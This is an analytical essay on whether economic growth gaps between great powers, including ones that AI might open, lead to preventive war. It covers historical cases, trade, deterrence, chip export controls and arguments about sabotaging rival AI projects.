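Suppose again, as in the earlier bargaining model, that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' joint output. The slower-growing state can then prefer war only if the yearly percentage rise in its rival's chance of winning exceeds the rate at which the slower-growing state discounts the future. At the start, that rise is roughly the growth gap multiplied by the slower-growing state's share of joint output. For Britain and the United States in 1870, it was 2 points times a half, or 1 per cent a year.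 A government that values next year's benefits 3 per cent less than this year's would not have gone to war over a rise that small, even if the war cost it nothing. The figure for Britain and West Germany in 1950 was just under 2 per cent, which is also too low.

Japan and China started much further behind, so their chances of winning would have risen by about 4.5 and 6 per cent a year at first. Facing China in 1980, the same government would have preferred war if the two sides' total losses were less than about two and a half years' worth of whatever they were disputing. Japan was much weaker militarily than its output suggests, because its post-war constitution renounced war and it relied on American forces for defence. China is therefore the case that most needs explaining.

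### Britain gives way to the United States

Britain had its best chances to hold the United States back before 1870. In 1820 American output was only 35 per cent of Britain's. Purdue (2018) reviews Kori Schake's *Safe Passage*, a book about the handover of world leadership from Britain to the United States. In the first half of the nineteenth century Britain had overwhelming military strength but settled disputes over Canada's borders by negotiation. During the American Civil War the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, considered but rejected a policy that could have helped the Confederacy win.

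By the 1890s Britain was making most of the concessions in its disputes with the United States. *Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903* describes the disputes over Venezuela, a canal across Central America and the boundary of Alaska as complete American diplomatic victories that caused little resentment in Britain. In 1904 the British government stopped planning for a war with the United States, although the American navy was expanding fast.

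Schake thinks this happened because the two countries had become more alike. The United States had acquired an overseas empire, Britain had widened its electorate, and their policies had converged. She doubts that it could happen again with China, whose ideology has little appeal for Americans. Similarity may explain why relations were warm in the 1900s, but Britain had been giving way for decades before that, when far fewer Britons could vote. Similarity also did not end the rivalry. According to War on the Rocks, the British government worried more about American power than Japanese power in 1922, and the naval treaties of that year aimed above all to prevent competition between Britain and the United States.

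A plainer explanation is that Britain had little to gain from fighting the United States. It had more dangerous rivals in Europe, Canada was very hard to defend, and the United States mostly wanted things Britain could give up without serious harm.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons make war more destructive. In the version of Powell's model where war permanently destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, even a perfectly patient United States would have fought to stop China's rise between 1980 and 2010 only if war destroyed less than about a quarter of it. For much of that time, China had only around twenty missiles that could reach the American mainland, but those could have destroyed several large cities, and few imaginable disputes between the two countries were worth that loss.

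The Soviet Union's last decades are better evidence, because few of the other explanations apply. By Maddison's figures, Soviet output fell from 43 per cent of American output in 1973 to 34 per cent in 1990. The Soviet Union was an authoritarian state with little Western trade to lose and a huge army in the middle of Europe. It invaded Afghanistan in 1979, but it never attacked the United States or its NATO allies in Europe.

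Nuclear weapons can't be the whole explanation, since they didn't exist when the United States overtook Britain. They may not fully explain American restraint towards China either. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States might soon be able to destroy China's long-range nuclear forces in a first strike. If they were right, China's nuclear deterrent was weak during some of its fastest-growing years, yet there was no sign that Washington wanted a war.

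Smaller wars can still happen between nuclear-armed states. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and Indian and Pakistani troops fought at Kargil in 1999, when both sides had nuclear weapons. A rival's attempt to build nuclear weapons can also provoke an attack, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Deterrence depends on both sides having weapons that would survive a first strike. If a new technology, perhaps AI, let one side find and destroy the other's weapons, a declining state would again have a reason to consider attacking.

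### Trade that states expect to keep

A growing country that can buy oil, iron and food abroad has little reason to conquer the places that produce them. Critics usually object that Britain and Germany traded heavily before going to war in 1914. Copeland replies, in a 2015 book on economic interdependence, that trade keeps the peace only while states expect it to last. If a state that depends on imports thinks its suppliers are about to cut it off, its dependence becomes a reason to fight.

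That leaves open why a state would expect to be cut off. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, trace the problem to the power of the leading state, which can't credibly promise to leave a weaker one's economy alone. In their model the weaker state decides how much to invest, and the stronger one can then use tariffs or sanctions to take part of the result. The weaker state ends up with roughly the share it could have won by fighting. If *p* is its chance of winning, π(*I*) is the output from an investment *I*, and each unit of investment costs *k*, it stops investing when

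p π′(I) = k

A state that could keep all its output would invest until π′(*I*) = *k*. If, for example, output is twice the square root of investment and *k* is 1, that state invests 1, produces 2 and gains 1. A state with an even chance of winning a war invests only 0.25, and the two states' combined gain is 0.75. With one chance in four, it invests about 0.06, and the combined gain is about 0.44. So even without a war, the two states lose a quarter of the possible gain in the first case and more than half in the second.

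In the simplest, two-period version, war breaks out if peace wastes more than about twice the two sides' combined cost of war per period. This waste is greater when the weaker state is very weak, so a very weak state may attack a much stronger one, even if it expects to be stronger later. In Fearon's and Powell's models, by contrast, a rising state prefers to wait.

Monteiro and Debs think war is less likely if the weaker state has its own sphere of influence, as the United States did in the Americas in the late nineteenth century, or if international institutions make it harder to single out one country. Germany and Japan had neither protection in the 1930s, and both ended up at war with the United States.

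Japan fits this theory better than Germany does. Hitler set out his plans for conquest in eastern Europe in a book he wrote in 1928, after several years of heavy American lending to Germany. Between 1921 and 1931 Germany received 27 billion marks in private American loans and paid 19.1 billion in reparations. In April 1939 Roosevelt offered to discuss free trade and arms control if Hitler promised not to attack any of more than thirty countries. Monteiro and Debs reply, correctly, that the United States couldn't bind itself to keep treating Germany generously, but Hitler gave no sign that he would have accepted even a binding promise.

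Japan's later history is the best evidence for the trade explanation. It had as little oil of its own in 1960 as in 1941, but it could now buy what it needed and sell its goods in America. New America's *The Future of Chinese Growth* (2011) notes that many Western observers worried that Japan would dominate the world economy. That worry led only to trade disputes. But by then Japan had also lost a war, adopted a new constitution and become an American ally.

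Open trade has weakened since Monteiro and Debs wrote. They expected it to help keep the United States and China at peace, because China's membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) made it expensive for Washington to restrict Chinese trade. The WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China replied with 125 per cent. Both countries made large cuts to these tariffs in May.

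Beckley (2025), in *The Stagnant Order and the End of Rising Powers*, estimates that China could lose 14 to 21 per cent of its GDP in a trade cutoff, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for the United States. Rhodium Group describes China's growth as entirely dependent on exports.

Cato Institute (2021) argued that dependence on the world economy would make war extremely damaging for China's rulers. In Copeland's theory, the same dependence could push them towards war if they believed that foreign markets would close anyway, because they would then expect to lose that trade even without a war. There is little sign yet that they believe this. China's trade surplus passed a trillion dollars in 2025, as exporters shut out of America found buyers elsewhere.

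### The declining value of conquest

Even a state that fears for its trade may find little worth taking. Beckley writes that nearly 90 per cent of corporate assets in advanced economies are now intangible, such as software, patents and brands. A conqueror might take a software company's offices and find that its engineers had left the country. Beckley also counts more than 160 foreign occupations since 1900 that faced insurgencies, as cheap rifles and rockets spread.

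The political scientist Peter Liberman argued against this view in 1996. He found that a ruthless occupier can extract a great deal from a modern economy, as Germany did from occupied France, because people with jobs and families mostly keep working. His evidence comes from factories and mines, though, and may not carry over to firms whose value lies in what their staff know.

Leaders may also have motives other than profit. Beckley himself thinks that conquest tempts stagnating powers such as Russia and China with resources, respect and neighbouring populations that are sometimes nearly twice as rich per head as their own. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is hard to explain as an economic investment. Oil fields are still easy to seize, as Iraq showed in Kuwait in 1990, and they matter more to a state that can't buy oil. If states lose access to trade, conquest becomes more valuable again.

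This argument applies only to opportunistic war. A state that attacks because it fears its rival's growth can achieve its aim by destroying the rival's software industry, even if it could never run that industry itself. A software economy may be harder to plunder than a coalfield, but it may also be easier to cripple if it depends on a few data centres and power stations and on thousands of specialists who can't be replaced.

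### Democracies in decline

In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, Schweller (1992) found that no democracy had ever started a preventive war, although declining authoritarian leaders had often preferred one. Declining democracies instead accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending on the rising state's form of government. For example, Britain accommodated a democratic United States, while the United States armed and formed alliances against the Soviet Union.

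Voters have good reasons to dislike preventive war. It takes lives and tax money now to avoid a danger that may never come, and a leader who starts one can't prove that it prevented something worse. In a later article, *Preventive war*, Levy adds that elected leaders may have shorter time horizons, because a war now would hurt them politically and they can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. In the bargaining model, a shorter time horizon means discounting the future more heavily, which makes war over a slow power shift less likely.

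The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 counts against the idea that democracies avoid preventive war. Shortly before the invasion, Silverstone (2003) reported in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* that 77 per cent of the Senate and 69 per cent of the House had voted to authorise force. Opponents in Congress most often objected that Iraq posed no imminent threat. Most supporters accepted this but thought the risk of terrorists obtaining Iraqi weapons justified war.

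Schweller claimed only that democracies do not fight preventive wars against strong opponents, and Iraq was weak. The invasion of Iraq therefore refutes the popular version of his claim, that democracies never fight preventive wars, but not the claim itself. Israel's attacks on Iraq and Iran are also consistent with his claim, since neither target was a great power. Levy still considers Schweller's claim too strong and prefers the weaker claim that democracies are less likely to choose preventive war.

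It is hard to test whether democracies are less likely to attack rising rivals. Only a few democracies have faced a strong rising rival, and since 1949 the strongest of these rivals have had nuclear weapons. Autocracies have often held back too. Schweller notes that France under Napoleon III stayed out of the 1866 war in which Prussia defeated Austria and took control of northern Germany. If voters restrain democracies mainly because they fear casualties, this restraint will weaken as drones replace soldiers. It would also disappear in a democracy that became authoritarian.

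### Brakes that arrived together

Nuclear weapons, American alliances and open trade all arrived within a few years of 1945, so a comparison of the years before and after can't separate them. The peaceful cases differ in which brakes they had:

| Peaceful case | Both sides had nuclear weapons | Allied through the United States | Mostly open trade | Slower-growing side a democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
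| United States and Britain, 1870–1913 | No | No | On Britain's side only | Increasingly |
| West Germany and Britain, 1950–1973 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan and the United States, 1950–1973 | No | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| China and the United States, 1980–2010 | Yes | No | Increasingly | Yes |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1973–1990 | Yes | No | No | No |

None of the four brakes is present in every case, so none is necessary for peace. The effects of alliances and trade are almost impossible to separate for West Germany and Japan, because the United States opened its market to both partly to strengthen them as allies. Nuclear weapons acted more or less alone only in the Soviet case, where the growth gap was small, at about 1.3 points. China is the only case with a large growth gap and no alliance. It had nuclear weapons and growing trade throughout, so its peaceful rise doesn't show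 whether either would have been enough alone.

### If no great power is rising

Beckley now argues that these restraints may matter less, because no country is rising fast enough to overturn the balance of power. Five new great powers emerged between 1850 and 1949, but only one, China, has emerged since. China's output fell from 70 per cent of America's in 2020 to 64 per cent in 2024. Its working-age population will shrink by about 240 million over the next 25 years, while America's grows by about 8 million. Beckley expects more danger at first, as stagnating powers use force while they still can, but fewer wars for world leadership in the long run.

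The fall from 70 to 64 per cent is weak evidence for this. Beckley measures output in dollars at market exchange rates, so a strong dollar and falling Chinese prices lower China's share even if its factories produce more. By official figures, China's real output was still growing faster than America's in those years. Market exchange rates are a reasonable guide to what a country can buy abroad, but China makes most of its own weapons and pays for them in its own currency.

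Ageing may be a more lasting restraint on war. Beckley cites the political scientist Mark Haas, who expects a "geriatric peace" because older societies have fewer recruits and must spend more on pensions and health care. The median age in the major powers was in the mid-twenties in 1914 and is now about 40 or more in all of them. In a Tufts Now interview, Beckley gave Germany and Japan as examples of older societies that are reluctant to fight. But Russia, whose median age is also about 40, has lost hundreds of thousands of soldiers in Ukraine without ending the war.

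Beckley's forecast also depends on artificial intelligence adding only about one percentage point a year to growth, which he says most economists expect. He is sceptical of forecasts that AI will raise world growth to 30 per cent, because hospitals still need nurses and restaurants still need cooks. If growth came anywhere near 30 per cent in one country first, the gap would be several times larger than the one between China and the United States, and far larger than any gap that has ended without war.

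## How large a growth gap AI could open between states

China's economy was still growing faster than America's in late 2026, by about 2.3 percentage points on official figures. It grew 4.5 per cent over the year to the third quarter (Xinhua, *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3*, 2026). The American headline figure for that quarter, 4.3 per cent, is not directly comparable because it is a three-month change converted to a yearly rate. On the same basis, American growth was 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026), 2.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 (US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026*, 2026) and 2.2 per cent in the second (BEA, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Together the four quarters come to about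 2.2 per cent over the year.

If that gap lasted, and prices and exchange rates stayed the same, China's output, which was 64 per cent of America's in 2024, would match it in about 20 years. If China's true growth rate is half the official one, as Beckley says many economists believe, there is no gap.

American companies lead in AI, which is the main reason to expect the growth gap to change direction. So far, though, AI has added little to American output. Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that GDP is only about 0.3 per cent higher than it would have been without the boom in building data centres. The effect is small because American firms import most of the equipment. Including the rise in share prices that came with the boom brings it to about 0.6 per cent. Torsten Slok's estimate, reported in EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist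 Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026), is much larger, probably because he counted the spending itself and did not estimate what the rest of the economy would have done without it.

Both estimates concern spending on AI, which is a poor guide to what AI lets a country produce. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that AI's effect on productivity across the economy was still small. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate today's AI.

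### What a lead of a few months is worth

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI models into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Its comparison through about the start of 2026 shows Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could reach nine months.

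The American lead over China looks negligible on other measures, but even a small difference in scores can take months to close. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as saying that the gap "has effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 per cent in October. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on its index. Leading models scored a little over 150 at the time, so a gap of about 5 per cent amounted to a delay of four months.

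The effect of a delay depends on how much AI raises growth. If AI raised American growth to 15 per cent a year, and Chinese growth rose from 4.5 per cent to the same rate seven months later, American output would gain about 6 per cent relative to China's. After that, the two economies would grow at the same rate. A nine-month delay would increase the gain to about 7 per cent. Both figures are close to the 6.4 per cent above which war became possible in the earlier bargaining model, so even a lead of months could matter if growth rose that much. If AI raised growth only to 6 per cent, the seven-month delay would produce a gain of less than 1 per cent.

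Most other countries are further behind the United States than China is. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment. AI may therefore open a growth gap between these two countries and the rest of the world before it opens one between the two of them.

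### What economists expect

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the four estimates he multiplied. Tasks that AI could affect make up 20 per cent of GDP, and firms will find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those. Automation cuts costs by 27 per cent on average, and labour accounts for 53.5 per cent of the value of the work. Multiplying these gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

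Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put 60, 50, 40 and 57 per cent into the same formula and got 6.8 per cent of extra growth over ten years. Each input is at most three times Acemoglu's, but the inputs are multiplied together, so the result is ten times as large. The extra 0.68 points a year would still close less than a third of the measured gap with China, even if China gained nothing from AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. They expected growth of about 2.5 per cent a year. On average, they gave a 14 per cent chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots could do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Their median growth forecast for that scenario was 3.5 per cent a year,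 less than China's official rate today.

That seems low for a world in which machines can do most jobs better than people. The economists' reasons were that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, that power stations and data centres take years to build, and that no rich country has ever sustained growth of 10 per cent or more. The last reason is weak, because no country has ever had such machines. The respondents were also very uncertain, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent for growth in 2050 given rapid progress.

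*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios without saying how likely each one is. By 2030, GDP is 1.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 per cent higher in the middle one and 32 per cent higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and American growth reaches 15 per cent a year. If China were still growing at 4.5 per cent, the United States would be growing more than 10 percentage points faster, a larger gap than China's lead over the United States in China's fastest decades.

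Their model leaves out rapid advances in robotics and some ways AI could speed up AI research, so growth could be even higher. Physical work also slows research in the model, so the gain from new ideas stays small even in the extreme scenario.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Tom Davidson makes the case for a much larger gap in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He considers what would happen after a country developed robots that could do physical work and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. He calls the essay speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

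An economy today can turn its output into more machines, but not quickly into more workers. Doubling the machines without doubling the workers who use them less than doubles output. If AI systems and robots could do the work, a country could use its output to build more labour as well as more machines. Some of the extra labour would do research, and the improved technology would raise output further. Growth could then become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises over time. Davidson uses this equation:

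Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's initial output, *t* is the time in years and *k* sets the strength of the feedback. Under this equation, the growth rate equals *k* times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

In this example, *k* is 0.001, and two economies of size 30 and 20, roughly those of the United States and China in trillions of dollars, start out growing at 3 and 2 per cent.

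| Years | Larger economy | Its growth (per cent) | Smaller economy | Its growth (per cent) | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 3 | 20 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 43 | 4.3 | 25 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 75 | 7.5 | 33 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 120 | 12 | 40 | 4 | 3 |
| 30 | 300 | 30 | 50 | 5 | 6 |

The ratio hardly changes in the first decade but doubles from 3 to 6 in the last five years. The growth gap widens from 1 percentage point at the start to 25 in year 30. With exponential growth at equal rates, the ratio would have stayed at 1.5.

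The equation gives the larger economy infinite output after 33 years, so it must stop holding before then, as growth runs into physical limits. If both countries face the same limits, the smaller one would eventually catch up. Davidson accepts this, but thinks the leader could make its lead permanent by using it to take new resources, for example in space.

The result also depends heavily on how strongly size affects growth. If doubling an economy's size raised its growth rate by about 40 per cent instead of doubling it, and the larger economy again started at 3 per cent, the ratio after 30 years would be about 2, not 6. Nobody has data on an economy run by AGI, so the right figure is unknown. The equation is also wrong about the present, because China has the smaller economy but is growing faster.

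### Trade and the need for half the world

Davidson argues that the unit in his equation should be a trading bloc, because countries that trade share the gains from each other's growth. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with each other, they would form the larger economy and pull ahead. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output.

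Davidson thinks America's lead in AI could raise its share of world output above half. He says Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would put the United States at about 70 per cent. He seems to mean the ratio of America's output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. But on Maddison's figures, Britain's share rose only from about 5 to 9 per cent between 1820 and 1870, so an eightfold rise must cover a much longer period. An increase like the one in those 50 years would leave the United States below 40 per cent.

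The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so the argument works better for a bloc than for a single country. But if 51 of 100 equal members can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25, and members who foresaw this might refuse to take part. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

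Even the largest economy depends on others for essential goods. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that chipmakers need, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could replace them. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. Because all would shrink by the same proportion, a leader with more than half of world output would keep that share, and it could still outgrow the others. It could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get better terms.

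Whether a government would accept such a loss depends on how fast its economy is already growing. An economy that doubled every year would recover from a fall to a third of its output in about 19 months, while one growing at 3 per cent a year would take 37 years. The objection is therefore decisive at today's growth rates and weakens only after AI has sped up growth enormously.

### Diffusion

Davidson considers diffusion, the spread of a technology from the society that developed it to others, the most serious objection. Followers can copy technologies that the leader has to discover, which is how Japan and China once grew much faster than the United States. AI has spread quickly so far. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that results improved as the model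 used more computing power on its answers, and that graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Davidson also thinks it unrealistic to stop other countries from obtaining a chip or a robot and taking it apart.

A leading state with AGI would have plenty of cognitive labour but would still need factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are in other countries. In Davidson's example, American AI systems would tell German workers how to use German machines to build better robots. Those robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there. American AI companies would compete fiercely for such deals, and a government that banned the deals would lower its own country's income.

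He concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it had more than half of world output, was willing to give up some income in the short run, and made a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks a bloc trying to leave authoritarian countries behind, or a small group that had seized power in the leading country, would be the most likely to try this. He is unsure whether the effort would succeed.

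In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have gained more from industrial revolutions by spreading a broadly useful technology through their whole economy than by inventing it or dominating the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity. Ding credits this to America's large supply of mechanical engineers, who could bring machine-made, interchangeable parts to one industry after another. Japan led in parts of the electronics industry in the 1980s, but the United States trained more software engineers and put computers to wider use.

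On this view, a seven-month lead in building models is a poor guide to future growth, and neither country has yet spread AI widely enough to settle which will grow faster. Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that China's open release of its AI models strengthens its dominance in manufacturing. China's output of industrial robots rose 29 per cent in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Xinhua. But Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than its research record suggests.

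Ding's cases unfolded over decades, which gave every country time to copy the inventions. If AI doubled the leader's output in a few years, followers would have far less time. AI may also need less of the retraining and reorganisation that slowed earlier technologies, since a system that can do an office job could start work without new buildings or a new generation of engineers.

### Chip export controls

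The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chips are a good target for a state that wants to slow its rival, because only a few companies can make them, while thousands of people can copy a training method. A shortage of chips slows the training of new models and limits how much work existing models can do, even for a country that has copied every American model. Chip controls therefore slow both the development of better models and the broad adoption that Ding considers decisive.

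For years, Chinese companies could avoid the controls by renting computing power from data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this practice. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad entirely. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Moonshot has reason to stress the damage.

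Chip controls leave China other ways to benefit from American AI. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They consider distillation especially important because its effect may be large and American companies could act to limit it.

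If much of China's progress does come from copying American models, a slowdown by American companies would narrow the gap less than people expect, because China would have less to copy. A follower that depends on copying is unlikely to overtake the leader, but it is also unlikely to fall far behind unless the leader blocks most of the follower's access to its technology at once. Current controls apply mainly to chips, while Davidson's scenario would also require the leader to withhold AI services, robots and designs that its own companies want to sell.

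### Military research could speed up first

A state could gain a military advantage from AI long before its economy grew faster. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in submarine detection tenfold. The following decade would bring a century of progress at the earlier pace. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first deployed, detection science would be fifty years beyond the point it would otherwise have reached when that submarine was due to retire.

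Missile submarines would survive a first strike because they are hard to find. A country that learned to track them could shift the balance of power even if its GDP grew no faster than before. Such a shift would resemble the Soviet atomic test of 1949 more than Germany's economic overtaking of Britain. The research behind it would barely show up in GDP. The US Defense Department expected to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025, about 0.5 per cent of US GDP. National accounts value such research at its cost, so a tenfold rise in discoveries from the same budget would leave GDP unchanged at first.

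The tenfold speed-up is an illustration, not a forecast. Carollo and colleagues write that AI tools already appear to be speeding up some research, including protein science and AI research itself. Submarine detection is harder to speed up. AI might help to find materials for far more sensitive magnetic sensors, but Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough when they wrote. A navy would still have to build the sensors, test them at sea and spread them across an ocean. Pruet and colleagues also quote a warning by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI could slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories, which would lead scientists to keep those theories for longer.

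Armed forces may also be slow to use what researchers find. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs the technology. Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies.

Pruet and colleagues also ask whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power would make discoveries decisively faster, and find that nobody knows. If AI abilities improve smoothly as computing power grows, a modest lead in chips should bring a modest military lead. If they improve in jumps, the same lead could make one side far better at a particular task, such as finding submarines or breaking codes, while the two economies stayed about the same size. Governments can follow a rival's economic growth in published statistics, but they may not learn of a discovery made in a data centre until the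 weapon based on it exists.

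## Whether a state falling behind in AI would attack

In Powell's model, a declining state attacks when the power it is about to lose outweighs the damage a war would do. Ordinary growth gaps are usually too small for that. AI could change how much power shifts and how quickly, whether the declining state sees the shift coming, whether an attack would stop it, and how much damage the war would do. A government may fear what a rival's AI systems will discover even if it can't see inside them. China, whose models trail America's by several months, is the state most likely to face the choice of whether to attack soon.

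Strategists worry most about a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that one country could impose its will on all the others. A weak state normally keeps some bargaining power because conquering it would bring heavy losses, which Powell's condition includes as the rising state's losses from fighting later. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could win with almost no losses, so its rivals could no longer count on keeping anything. A government that was sure a rival was about to gain such an advantage would do better to fight now, even at poor odds. Much of the disagreement is about how sure a government could be.

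### The case for expecting sabotage or attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known version of the argument. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that built superintelligence and kept control of it could dominate everyone else. If the rival lost control, the AI itself might threaten everyone. Other states would have reason to stop the project in either case.

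Under what Hendrycks and colleagues call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), any state that tried to get sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals could start by spying, go on to corrupt a training run in secret, and eventually bomb the data centre. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to stop most attempts before they start, so they predict a tense peace, with war if deterrence fails. Debs and Monteiro similarly think a credible threat of attack deters weapons programmes.

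*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the AI race between two states. In these models, the states typically end up sabotaging each other, and the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable. Cooperation to limit the technology became possible when the models included dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

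Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the reasons Americans give for racing to superintelligence. Advocates say that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both claims are true, China and Russia must see an American project as a threat to their survival and may attack it. They would have to do so before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack pre-emptive, but the usual term is preventive.

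They allow three exceptions. A state could race safely if its rivals didn't know how much superintelligence mattered, but that contradicts the second claim. It could hide the project, but that would be hard with a project so large. Or its rivals could believe they might still win, which requires a close race. If they are right, China's lag of several months gives it a reason to hold back from attacking, and American export controls that lengthen the lag make an attack more tempting.

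Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their argument depends on AI giving the winner of a race a decisive advantage. It should therefore worry anyone who wants to race because they expect the winner to dominate. It is much weaker if AI spreads through the economy like electricity, because then no state would gain such an advantage or have a strong reason to attack.

Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, reaches a similar conclusion using Fearon's two explanations of war, private information and commitment problems. Each side would know things about its own AI that the other didn't, which makes it harder to agree on who is stronger. Delaney thinks the commitment problem is worse. Other countries usually punish a state that breaks a treaty, but they could not punish one with a decisive strategic advantage. So the real problem is that a rival with superintelligence could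 not guarantee that it would share the benefits and leave other countries alone. If it could, they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

### How suddenly power would shift

Delaney puts the chance that a country with sole possession of superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50 per cent. A reader who had looked into the same question replied that it was under 10 per cent, arguing that the country would need a reliable way to stop nuclear retaliation and that most of the weapons people imagine would not provide one. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), Fearon is also sceptical, arguing that countermeasures could defeat such weapons and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

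The most detailed argument against a sudden shift comes from the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields. Advances in biology or strategy would come slowly, because those subjects are too complicated for intelligence alone to master. Discoveries would also have to be tested, and factories built to make new machines. There would be no single moment when one country had a complete advantage, so its rivals would never face a last chance to stop it.

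Progress in 2026 makes parts of this argument less reassuring. AI has settled famous mathematical problems within months, faster than most mathematicians expected. But mathematics needs no factories, so this is weak evidence that AI would improve submarines or missile defences as quickly. Krainin showed that a gradual shift can also be dangerous, because a patient state may fight over slow changes that add up. A partial economic shift can matter too. In the earlier example, American growth jumps to 15 per cent a year seven months before Chinese growth rises from 4.5 per cent to the same rate, and the United States gains about 6 per cent relative to China. That is near the point where war becomes possible in the bargaining model, though even a slightly larger shift would justify only a war that did almost no damage.

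### What a rival could see

A state that wants to stop a power shift has to know when it is coming. Nuclear programmes have measurable signs of progress, such as Iran's stock of enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent. Delaney notes that satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it runs or what the resulting model can do, and that companies may keep their best models to themselves for longer. Rendall and colleagues add that existing tests of AI are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to.

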